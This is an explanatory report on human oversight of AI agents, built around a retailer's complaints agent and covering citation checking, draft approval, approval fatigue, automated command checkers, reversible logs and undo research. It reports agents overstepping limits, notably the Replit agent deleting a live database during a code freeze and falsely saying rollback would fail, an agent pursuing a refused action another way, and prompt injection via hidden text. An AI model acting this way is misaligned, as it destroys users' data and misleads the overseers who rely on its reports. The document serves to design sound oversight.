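In everyday use, people rarely open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing data of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. Pew counted clicks on only the first three links and collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so it may have missed some clicks. Many searches also concern trivial things that nobody needs to verify. An employee deciding refunds has more reason to check, but also has 200 cases a day to get through.

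People respond to citations even when they don't open them. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Those who saw citations trusted the answers more, and five citations had no more effect than one. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random links from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues report that the random links still raised trust compared with no citations, though less than relevant links did.

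Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%, and a check meant only hovering the mouse over a citation number to see a web address. Answers that people checked got lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues suggest that people were more likely to check answers they already doubted, so this result doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust. They also found that people who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than people who saw no citations. Citations could therefore make the retailer's employees trust a false summary more, unless someone checks the citations.

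Some layouts get people to look at sources more often. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) describes two experiments in which participants questioned an AI assistant and wrote a short essay on a policy issue, such as universal health care. The sources appeared in one of four layouts: a collapsible list, a card that opened when the participant hovered over a citation, a footer below each answer, or a sidebar that lined up each source with the text citing it. The first experiment had 394 participants, including a group who saw no sources. People hovered over source cards about 27 times with the footer and 24 times with the sidebar, compared with four to five times with the other layouts. But in every layout, they clicked through to a source less than once on average during the session.

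Participants who used the sidebar also changed their agreement with the proposition they were writing about more than those who saw no sources, regardless of the number of citations. The sidebar's designers might not want this effect. Since few of these participants opened a source, simply seeing evidence beside the text may have helped to persuade them.

The second experiment, reported in He and Liu's *Seeing to Think?* (2026), tested the same four layouts with 372 participants and also measured essay quality. Participants again hovered a lot but clicked little, and trust did not differ significantly between the layouts. When the assistant gave few citations, sidebar users' essays scored lower for critical thinking than those of people using the collapsible list, but their relative scores rose as it gave more. A rough calculation from the published coefficients puts the crossover at around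 20 citations in a session, well above what a complaint summary with six claims would have.

Hover cards may suit short summaries better, because users could check one source and go straight back to writing. As citations increased, hover-card users judged the strength of evidence better than collapsible-list users did. But the experiment required everyone to cite at least four sources, so they had to pay some attention to the citations, and a model graded the essays. The two experiments and the studies by Ding and colleagues and Pew also didn't measure how many false claims readers catch, which matters most to the retailer.

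### Making checks quick enough to happen

If each summary contains six claims, the retailer's agent produces 1,200 claims a day. Suppose an employee needs five seconds to compare a claim with a passage already on the screen, and 30 seconds to open a linked document and find the passage. Checking every claim would take 100 minutes a day with passages and ten hours with links. A busy team can't spare ten hours a day. Even the 100-minute check requires a lot of concentration on claims that are mostly correct, so people will start to skip them.

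The retailer can have employees check fewer passages but make those checks mandatory. In most complaints, only a few facts could change the outcome, such as an earlier replacement, the end of the refund period or an injury. The software could show the passages with those facts first and require the employee to confirm each one before the case moves on. Checking three per case would take about 50 minutes a day. The other passages would stay on screen for anyone with doubts, and the same passages could appear beside the agent's recommendation.

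Before a person checks a summary, software can confirm that every quotation appears in the file, and a second model can test whether each passage supports its claim. Hirsch and colleagues compared their automated judge with human reviewers on 50 sentences, and the two chose the same label 76% of the time. That is good enough to decide which claims a person should look at first, but putting a green tick beside the rest would be risky. Some of the ticks would be wrong, and if random links can raise people's trust, ticks probably can too.

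The check also has to happen before anyone else relies on the summary. In the grinder case, the employee reads the passage beside the claim "the retailer has already sent a replacement" and finds only a general promise to replace faulty goods. She deletes the claim before the agent drafts its reply.

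## Approving a draft before it is sent

In the grinder case, an employee has deleted the false claim from the summary, and the agent now writes to the customer. It might still promise the money within two days when refunds take ten, or attach another customer's invoice. How many such mistakes the employee catches when she reviews the reply before it is sent depends on what the software shows her and how many other drafts she has had to approve that day.

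### The approval procedure

The agent can save drafts but not send them. The retailer sets this limit in the agent's access token, the digital key that defines what the agent may do in the mail system, so hidden text in a complaint letter can't override it.

When a draft is ready, the software freezes it and shows the employee exactly what the customer would receive: the full text, every recipient (including anyone copied in), the attachments and the real address behind each link. The passages from the file that support the reply appear beside it.

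Reading the agent's description of a message is no substitute for reading the message itself. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people supervising commercial agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the action it carried out. In one travel booking, the agent listed the start date as 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

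The employee then accepts, edits or rejects the draft. If she returns it to the agent for revision, the software should mark every change in the new version. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. Some felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere.

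A rejection should also tell the agent what was wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. Similarly, if an employee rejects a reply because no refund is due, the complaints agent might offer the same refund in different words unless she can rule out the offer itself.

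The employee's approval covers only one version of the message. To enforce this, the software computes a hash of the text, recipients and attachments and stores it with the approval. The hash is a short string that changes if any of them are altered. Just before sending, the software computes the hash again and cancels the approval if the two differ. Without this check, the agent could rewrite the message after she had approved it.

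Approval should also expire, perhaps at the end of the working day, or immediately if the case changes. For example, if the customer writes again an hour later to say that the cracked lid cut her hand, the approved apology is no longer adequate, even though its text hasn't changed.

The message is sent by a separate process, which is ordinary software with no AI model in it. This process accepts only a version with a valid approval, and it uses each approval once, so a network fault can't cause it to send the same message twice.

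Finally, the software records who made the decision and when, the exact version of the letter, the sources the reviewer was shown and any edits. If a bad letter reaches a customer, the retailer can then find out whether a reviewer missed the mistake or the letter bypassed review. The record also shows how long each decision took, so the retailer can spot someone who approves letters without reading them, such as a reviewer who approves 200 at three seconds each.

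### Approval fatigue

The best-known figures on approval fatigue come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, since most prompts concern harmless commands. The two rates also aren't fully comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan if she wants something different.

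Anthropic also tested attention directly, in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

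Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own work was at risk. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her files. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in their sessions.

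The study also tested commands, not messages. A letter may be easier to check than a command, because an employee can simply read it, while a tester has to work out what a line of code would do. But a mistake in a letter, such as "within two days" instead of "within ten days", may be harder to notice than a command that deletes a database. The catch rate for letters could therefore be higher or lower than for commands.

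Even so, the figures help show how much the catch rate matters. Suppose 2% of the retailer's 1,000 weekly replies, or 20, are wrong.

wrong replies sent = replies × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

If reviewers catch 13.6% of the 20, about 17 are still sent. At a catch rate of 5%, 19 are sent, and at 50%, ten are. Reviewers would have to catch 90% to reduce the number to two.

The retailer could instead require approval for every tool call, but at 12 calls per case, reviewers would get 12,000 prompts a week. If the team has about 17 hours a week for approvals, it can spend a minute on each reply or five seconds on each tool call. If each wrong reply involves one bad call, reviewers would be looking for one mistake in 600 prompts instead of one in 50 replies. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day would reach her fiftieth prompt after ten minutes, compared with two hours if she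 approved only replies. Nobody knows whether attention to replies falls at the same point as in Anthropic's coding sessions, but asking about every call would use up attention on routine reads.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

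### How practitioners decide

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

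But people don't treat all requests alike. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The retailer's software can therefore highlight whatever is unusual about a draft, such as a recipient who isn't on the case, an attachment or a promise of money. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts show whether an action can be undone. An employee who sees "cannot be recalled" beside every letter will soon stop noticing it, though, so the retailer should save such warnings for letters with more at stake.

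Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve drafts when they are tired or facing a deadline. This complicates the common advice to relax approval as an agent proves reliable. If employees have accepted 300 apology letters in a row, the letters may all have been good, or the employees may have stopped reading them. The retailer would need to check a sample of the letters before dropping the approval step.

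### How people edit drafts

Research in health care covers a situation closer to the retailer's. Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and clinicians edit the drafts before sending them.

Editing a draft can produce a different reply from writing one unaided. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six radiation oncologists to answer simulated messages from cancer patients, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were similar in content to the drafts and differed significantly from the doctors' own replies. Compared with those replies, the drafts gave more general education but were less likely to tell a patient to come in for an examination.

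The doctors judged that 11 of 156 draft assessments (7.1%) could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the case was. The researchers suggest that doctors may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. The study was small and used a model from 2023, but well-written drafts can pose the same risk. A complaints agent could draft a polite reply about a refund for the grinder, and the employee might improve every sentence without asking whether the cut hand calls for a safety warning.

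Something similar happened when novices edited AI-drafted audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), one participant added a missing action to a scene from the film *Tangled* but kept the draft's reference to Rapunzel as "the woman". Most editors also left some subtle errors uncorrected, and errors about where things were in a scene were especially hard to spot.

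Clinicians do filter drafts, however. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the rest, though some subtle omissions were more common in the used drafts. An imperfect automated checker labelled the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

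Other hospitals report very different rates of use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals in a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital working in a language other than English used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its text.

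These clinicians turn down drafts much more often than Claude Code users refuse commands, but an unused draft doesn't always mean the clinician caught an error. She may prefer her own words, or the message may not need an answer. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that got no response, which gave clinicians more to review. The retailer can avoid this extra work by having the agent draft replies only for cases that need them.

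Review also takes up much of the time that drafting saves. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which the effort of reviewing drafts may offset. The hospital with the 58% rate found no overall saving because clinicians spent longer reading before they acted. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which reading time rose, replying took as long as before, and the replies grew longer.

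Better drafts would help. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting the drafts to each doctor's style reduced editing by 26%. The retailer could base its drafts on replies that experienced staff have written. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author of the research, still doesn't foresee a portal that replies to patients without a clinician editing the message first. As drafts improve, however, reviewers will see fewer mistakes and may find it harder to stay alert.

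### Each reply, a batch, a plan or only exceptions

The retailer can ask the employee to approve something other than individual replies, and the mistakes she may miss depend on what she approves.

| What the employee approves | Decisions a week | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply | 1,000 | Mistakes that look ordinary to a tired reader |
| Batches of 20 replies | 50 | One wrong reply among 19 good ones |
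| A plan for each reply | 1,000 short ones | Mistakes the agent makes when it writes the letter |
| Exceptions only | 200, if software selects one reply in five | Every wrong reply that the software does not select |

Approving drafts in batches saves clicks, but the employee still has just as much to read. If 2% of replies are wrong, the chance that a batch of 20 contains at least one wrong reply is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Batch approval suits messages that differ only in a name, a date or an order number, because the employee can check the template once and then read down a list of the details. It doesn't suit letters about different complaints, because the employee has to read each one in full.

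A plan is shorter than a letter, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do consider plans. In the grinder case, the plan might be "refund the full price, apologise, do not ask her to return the grinder". The employee can judge that in a few seconds, before being influenced by a well-written draft.

But the letter may not follow the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. An employee who reads a plan to refund the full price can't tell from it whether the letter states the right amount or goes to the right person. The retailer can ask for approval of the plan for difficult decisions, but an employee still has to see the finished letter.

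If employees review only exceptions, the result depends on how well the software selects them.

overall catch rate = share of wrong replies selected × share of those that the employee catches

Suppose the software selects 200 replies, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The employee now has five times as long for each reply, and about one in 12 is wrong instead of one in 50. To match a colleague who reads all 1,000 and catches half of the wrong ones, she has to catch 10 of the 16, or about 63%. That seems achievable, but the other four wrong replies go out unread. The retailer won't know about them unless someone reads a random sample of the replies that the software let through.

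The software could select letters that promise money, include an attachment, mention an injury or make a claim without a source. Users can also write such rules, though Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which user-written policies blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval.

### When to ask for confirmation

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who oversaw their agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched in real time and talked most about reviewing afterwards. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all regularly used coding agents, so people in other occupations may oversee agents differently. For letters, the final review has to come before sending, but the retailer can choose whether to check earlier steps too.

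Zhou and colleagues built a model to decide when an agent should stop and ask. They based it on a pattern they observed in users, who check whether the result looks right, look back for the first mistake, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the later steps. Frequent checks take time, but there is more work to redo when a mistake is caught late. For each possible checkpoint, the model calculates roughly the following.

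expected time = time to confirm + chance of an error since the last check × time to find and fix it and redo the work + expected time for the rest of the task

It then chooses the checkpoints with the lowest total. The chance of an error grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 91% of the time, it has a 32% chance (0.91¹²) of completing 12 steps without a mistake.

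To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people confirmed only at the end. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had only the latest steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

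Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the error came late. The simulated agent made mistakes in nearly every trial, which may have made the checks look more useful than they would be with a reliable agent. The model also measures only time, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong flight or a misdirected email has other consequences. They suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

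For the complaints agent, the early mistakes that cause a lot of rework are in the summary. The employee can prevent some of that rework by checking the summary's key facts before the agent drafts anything. She still needs to approve the finished letter, even if doing so saves no time.

### Automated checks

An automated check avoids approval fatigue but makes its own mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post that put the approval rate for prompts at 93%, describes the company's version. File reads and some other low-risk actions skip the check. For the rest, a model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the model to approve a bad action, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach the model directly. A fast filter flags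 anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions at greater length.

The slower stage reduces false alarms but lets more bad actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. The full process also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation. If the same false-alarm rates applied to the retailer's 980 sound replies, the fast filter would stop about 83 a week and the full process about four.

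The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. A checker at the retailer could make the same mistake by reading a manager's instruction to "keep this customer happy" as permission for a refund outside the policy.

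Anthropic's August post also describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the automated check, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, and a model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

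A person may catch little of what an automated check misses. In the study of 1,053 testers, the check missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers caught only six of them, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review is more likely to add something if the person considers a different question from the checker, such as whether the retailer should make the offer at all.

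Automated checks also seem to work less well on messages than on commands. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford compared their checker's labels with a physician's on 100 drafts. When the checker could consult similar past exchanges, it found 58% of the errors the physician had labelled, and 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's. Without those exchanges, the figures were 29% and 23%. The task was harder than blocking dangerous commands because the checker had to name the type of error and judge whether a reply was complete and clinically sound.

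The retailer's checker should therefore have access to past replies by experienced staff. The checker also needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed another AI model's drafts and could look up facts to check them. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. The experiment didn't test people, but it suggests that an AI reviewer can also become complacent.

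The retailer can catch some mistakes with fixed rules, without a model's judgement. Rules can confirm that the recipient is the customer on the case, that every attachment belongs to that customer's order, and that the refund in the letter matches the approved amount. If software checks these details before the employee opens the draft, she can spend her minute judging whether the reply answers the complaint.

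Even with its check in place, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems an organisation runs on) themselves, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an update dated 22 October 2026, however, Anthropic announced that from the following week the check would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published data cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check would judge a letter to a customer. A retailer that wants a person to approve every letter should enforce this in its own mail system, where a change to an app's default settings can't remove it.

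## Logging record updates so that they can be reversed

At the retailer, an employee approves every reply, but nobody approves the notes and small corrections that the agent makes to customer records. The retailer accepts this because it expects to undo any bad change later. Whether it can depends on what its log contains and how soon someone notices the mistake.

### What each entry has to contain

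An investigator can use an audit log entry such as "complaints agent changed the delivery address of customer 20418 at 10:42" to trace the change, but an employee can't use it to restore the old address. Each entry in a reversible log also holds the old value and enough detail to tell whether restoring it is still safe.

For the delivery address that the agent overwrote in the grinder case, the entry might look like this.

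| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Complaints agent, version 3.2 |
| Acting for | Employee 117, customer service |
| Run | 4471 |
| Time | 12 March, 10:42:07 |
| Record and field | Customer 20418, delivery address |
| Old value | Flat 6, 14 Mill Lane |
| New value | 41 Station Road |
| Source | Customer's letter of 9 March: "I took it to your shop at 41 Station Road" |
| Record version | 17 before the change, 18 after it |
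| Operation that reverses it | Set the delivery address to the old value, if the record is still at version 18 |

Anyone who reads the source can see that the agent mistook the shop's address for the customer's. The agent's own explanation would be less useful, since a model can generate equally fluent justifications for right and wrong changes.

The run number links everything the agent did in one session, so an employee who finds one bad change can look up the agent's other actions in that session. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for undoing agents' actions, proposed a similar identifier that a system could use to find an agent's actions and potentially roll them back. The entry also names the employee who delegated the work, because she knows what she asked for.

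The record version shows whether anyone has changed the record since the logged update. Every change raises it by one, so if the customer's record is now at version 20, someone has edited it twice since that update, and restoring the old address might overwrite a correction.

The log should spell out the reversing operation because some changes are harder to reverse than a change of address. If the agent merges two customer records that it takes for duplicates, splitting them again works only if the log has kept both originals. Patil and colleagues give the example of sending a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. Deleting the message reverses sending it, but the delete command may also need the number of messages to delete, so the log should record that too.

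The database should write the log entry itself, in the same transaction as the change, so that neither can take effect without the other. If the agent wrote its own entries, a crash after the change but before the entry could leave the change unlogged, and an attacker who controlled the agent through hidden text could make it skip the log.

### Ways to keep the earlier state

The log works best for changes to single fields. The retailer can combine it with several other mechanisms, which cover different errors.

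A before-and-after preview can stop a bad change from reaching the record. Sitecore's *Review AI-proposed changes in the Chat interface* describes one in the company's website management software. The user may see the old value crossed out and the new one in an editable box. She can apply the changes, skip one of them or decline them all, and applied changes stay off the live website until she publishes them. But a preview is a form of approval, so users can develop the same fatigue. The retailer might show previews only for address changes and save notes directly to the record.

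With soft deletion, the software hides a deleted item but keeps it for a set period. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the cloud provider Railway holds deleted data for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo the deletion. Soft deletion doesn't help with overwritten data, and 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes data at six on Friday evening, the data is permanently gone by six on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

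Version history keeps earlier versions of a file or record. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked an agent to update page numbers in some old notes and went to lunch. The agent accidentally deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, but he recovered everything from Dropbox's version history. Customer records are harder to restore because several people may edit different fields. If an employee restores last week's version of the whole record to recover an address, she also loses the phone number that a colleague added yesterday.

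Event sourcing goes further by storing each change as an event and calculating the current record from the full list, much as a bank calculates a balance from deposits and withdrawals. Staff can reconstruct a record as it stood on any date, and they correct a mistake by adding another event. But few existing customer databases work this way, and converting one is a large project. Developers also have to make sure that replaying old events doesn't resend the emails.

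A snapshot is a copy of an entire database at one moment. Replit, a platform for building software with AI, offers both daily snapshots and restoration to a chosen point in time. Its documentation describes the daily snapshots as cheaper but with fewer restore points. Restoring a snapshot discards everyone's work since it was taken. If the retailer discovers at four in the afternoon that a run at two that morning was faulty, restoring the snapshot would recover some addresses but lose a day's orders. It would do better to load the snapshot into a separate database and copy back only the original values of the damaged fields.

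Replit's documentation also warns that restoring a database doesn't change the app's code, and rolling back the code doesn't change the production data. If an agent has changed both, the user has to restore both to the same point in time.

Finally, the agent can make its changes on a branch, a separate copy that staff compare with the live records before merging, as programmers routinely do with code. The method suits large jobs, such as reformatting thousands of addresses, because a reviewer can discard the whole branch if the changes look wrong. It would be inconvenient for single notes, since colleagues would see an out-of-date record until someone merged the branch. If the live records also change before the merge, the reviewer has to reconcile the two versions.

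### Changes that span several systems

Sending the customer a new grinder involves the warehouse, the courier and the customer database. The retailer's database can cancel an unfinished transaction in its own tables, but it can't cancel anything in the courier's system.

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling a long process as a "saga", a series of steps that each take effect separately. Developers pair every step with a compensating action that offsets it. If a step fails, the software carries out the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, notes that recent work on recovery for AI agents adapts this idea.

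| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve a grinder in the warehouse | Release it |
| Book the courier | Cancel the booking |
| Mark the complaint as resolved | Reopen it |
| Email the customer that a grinder is on its way | Send a correction |

Suppose the courier rejects the booking because it doesn't serve the address. The software releases the grinder, and everything is as it was before. If the email had gone out first, the customer would have received a promise and then a correction. The retailer should therefore send the email last, because it can't undo that step.

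Other people can see a saga's intermediate stages. While the grinder is reserved, another employee may tell a different customer that the product is out of stock, and releasing the grinder later doesn't reverse that conversation. A compensating action can also fail, for example because the courier's website is down, so the software must be able to retry it without cancelling something else by mistake.

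Sagas fit a fixed workflow better than an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, because someone has to write the compensating actions in advance. The retailer can write a compensating action for each tool instead of for each workflow. It can then use the log to see which compensating actions to run, whatever order the agent used the tools in.

### Reversing a faulty run

Suppose the retailer has the agent put its delivery addresses into a standard format overnight, and the run drops the flat number from 300 of them. Nine days later, a customer complains about a missing parcel. An employee finds the change in the log and uses its run number to find all 300 entries. She suspends the formatting job to prevent more damage, and software then compares each record with its log entry.

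300 altered records = 235 to restore + 40 to merge by hand + 25 that need compensating actions

In 235 cases, nobody has edited the record since the run, and nothing has shipped to the address. The employee checks a few of them, and the software restores the rest in one batch.

Staff have edited another 40 records since the run, so the versions of those records no longer match the log. One employee may have put the flat number back, while another may have entered a new address because the customer moved. If the software restored the old value automatically, the next parcel for the customer who moved would go to her former home. An employee therefore compares the value before the run, the value after it and the current value, then decides which to keep. A log that tracked versions field by field would leave fewer records to review, because the software could restore an address even if someone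 had since edited the phone number.

The other 25 changes have already triggered shipments. The software can restore these addresses, but the parcels have left the warehouse. An employee has to find out where each parcel is, then ask the courier to redirect it, send a replacement or apologise for the delay. Some parcels will have arrived anyway because the courier knew the customer.

If merging a record takes three minutes and sorting out a parcel takes 15, the manual work takes a little over eight hours, about three quarters of it on the 25 parcels. If someone had noticed the error on the first morning, before any edits or shipments, the software could have restored all 300 addresses within minutes.

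The reversal should add new entries to the log and leave the old ones in place. If the employee restores the wrong run, she can then reverse her correction the same way.

### Research on undo for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the proposed code beforehand. Judging the result only makes sense if people can undo a bad one, so the design gives agents two ways to reverse database changes. In the first, a language model writes a reverse operation for each database command. This lets other people keep working, but the reverse operation may be wrong. In the second, the database holds the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees that the user can cancel but slows the database down.

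To reduce that risk, *GoEX* has the model generate a simplified copy of the database as well, and tests the reverse operation on it. The copy may lack the unusual records that would make the operation fail. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues instead limit what the agent can access. Their paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often the undo works.

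Rollback was still rare in the literature in 2026. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. It distinguishes between reverting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, and reports that the last is even rarer.

Several recent systems handle recovery outside the working agent. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) records actions in a transaction log and reverses them, latest first, when a task can't be completed. It argues that relying on a model to plan the recovery is expensive and prone to hallucination. According to *POLAR*, STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of the actions carried out.

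*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with the environment, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the cancelled changes were still in place. It also keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

*Cordon* (2026), which wraps an agent's tool calls in transactions, reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. The trials used scripted failures with no calls to a language model, so they measure how quickly the software can restore files after someone has decided to do so, but not how often it would detect a failure.

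Other proposals consider reversibility before the agent acts. *POLAR* looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a tool call, and rejects the call if it isn't reversible enough. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way to declare how each tool call can be recovered or compensated for. It also points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets suppliers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but that under the protocol, users should not trust these labels unless they trust the supplier.

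The most detailed test results concern a seemingly minor fault, in which an agent's payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and may pay again. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, simulated this fault in 12 business workflows, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer. They ran each workflow with and without the fault, and calculated the recovery rate only from workflows that the agent could complete without it.

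recovery rate = workflows completed both with and without the fault ÷ workflows completed without it

Two small open models completed 2,406 of 2,880 runs (84%) without the fault, but only 1,124 of those 2,406 (47%) with it. When agents simply retried after an error, they produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53% of runs. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, had the same problem. With simple retries, they had a combined recovery rate of 21% and produced duplicates in 58% of runs.

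Sah and colleagues also tested a log kept on the agent's side. With the open models, it barely improved on simple retries (44% compared with 43%), because the agent couldn't tell from its own log whether the remote system had made the change. This is another reason for the retailer to have the database write the log.

A more effective remedy was an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore repeats. Only three of the 12 workflows originally used systems that supported these keys, and the commercial models' recovery rate was 33%. When the researchers extended support to all 12, the rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. The retailer should therefore ask its courier and payment provider whether they accept such keys.

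Faults that interrupted a change halfway were harder to recover from. In the four workflows where Sah and colleagues could test such faults, simple retries, idempotency keys and the agent's own log all had a recovery rate of zero. Checking the remote system's state before retrying allowed recovery in one of the four. In the others, the check missed the partial change or the agent had no suitable way to repair it.

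The tests left out snapshots because an agent can't take one of an outside payment system, and sagas because the agent had no compensating actions written in advance. A retailer that prepares such actions could do better than these results suggest. However, the simulated systems faced one fault at a time, while a real outage might disrupt the courier and the warehouse together.

### Deleted databases and lost backups

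The best-known deletion by an agent happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that a code freeze, meant to prevent any changes to live systems, was in force and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

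The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried it anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed the agent, so staff should always check for themselves what they can recover.

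In February 2026, an agent deleted a database and its backups. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure based on a file listing what already exists. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. The agent loaded the old file without his noticing. That file listed the real infrastructure of his online course platform, and the agent then ran the command to destroy everything on the list.

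The platform's database held two and a half years of student work. The automated snapshots Grigorev was counting on had disappeared with it. Amazon Web Services found a snapshot he could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage and runs every destructive command himself.

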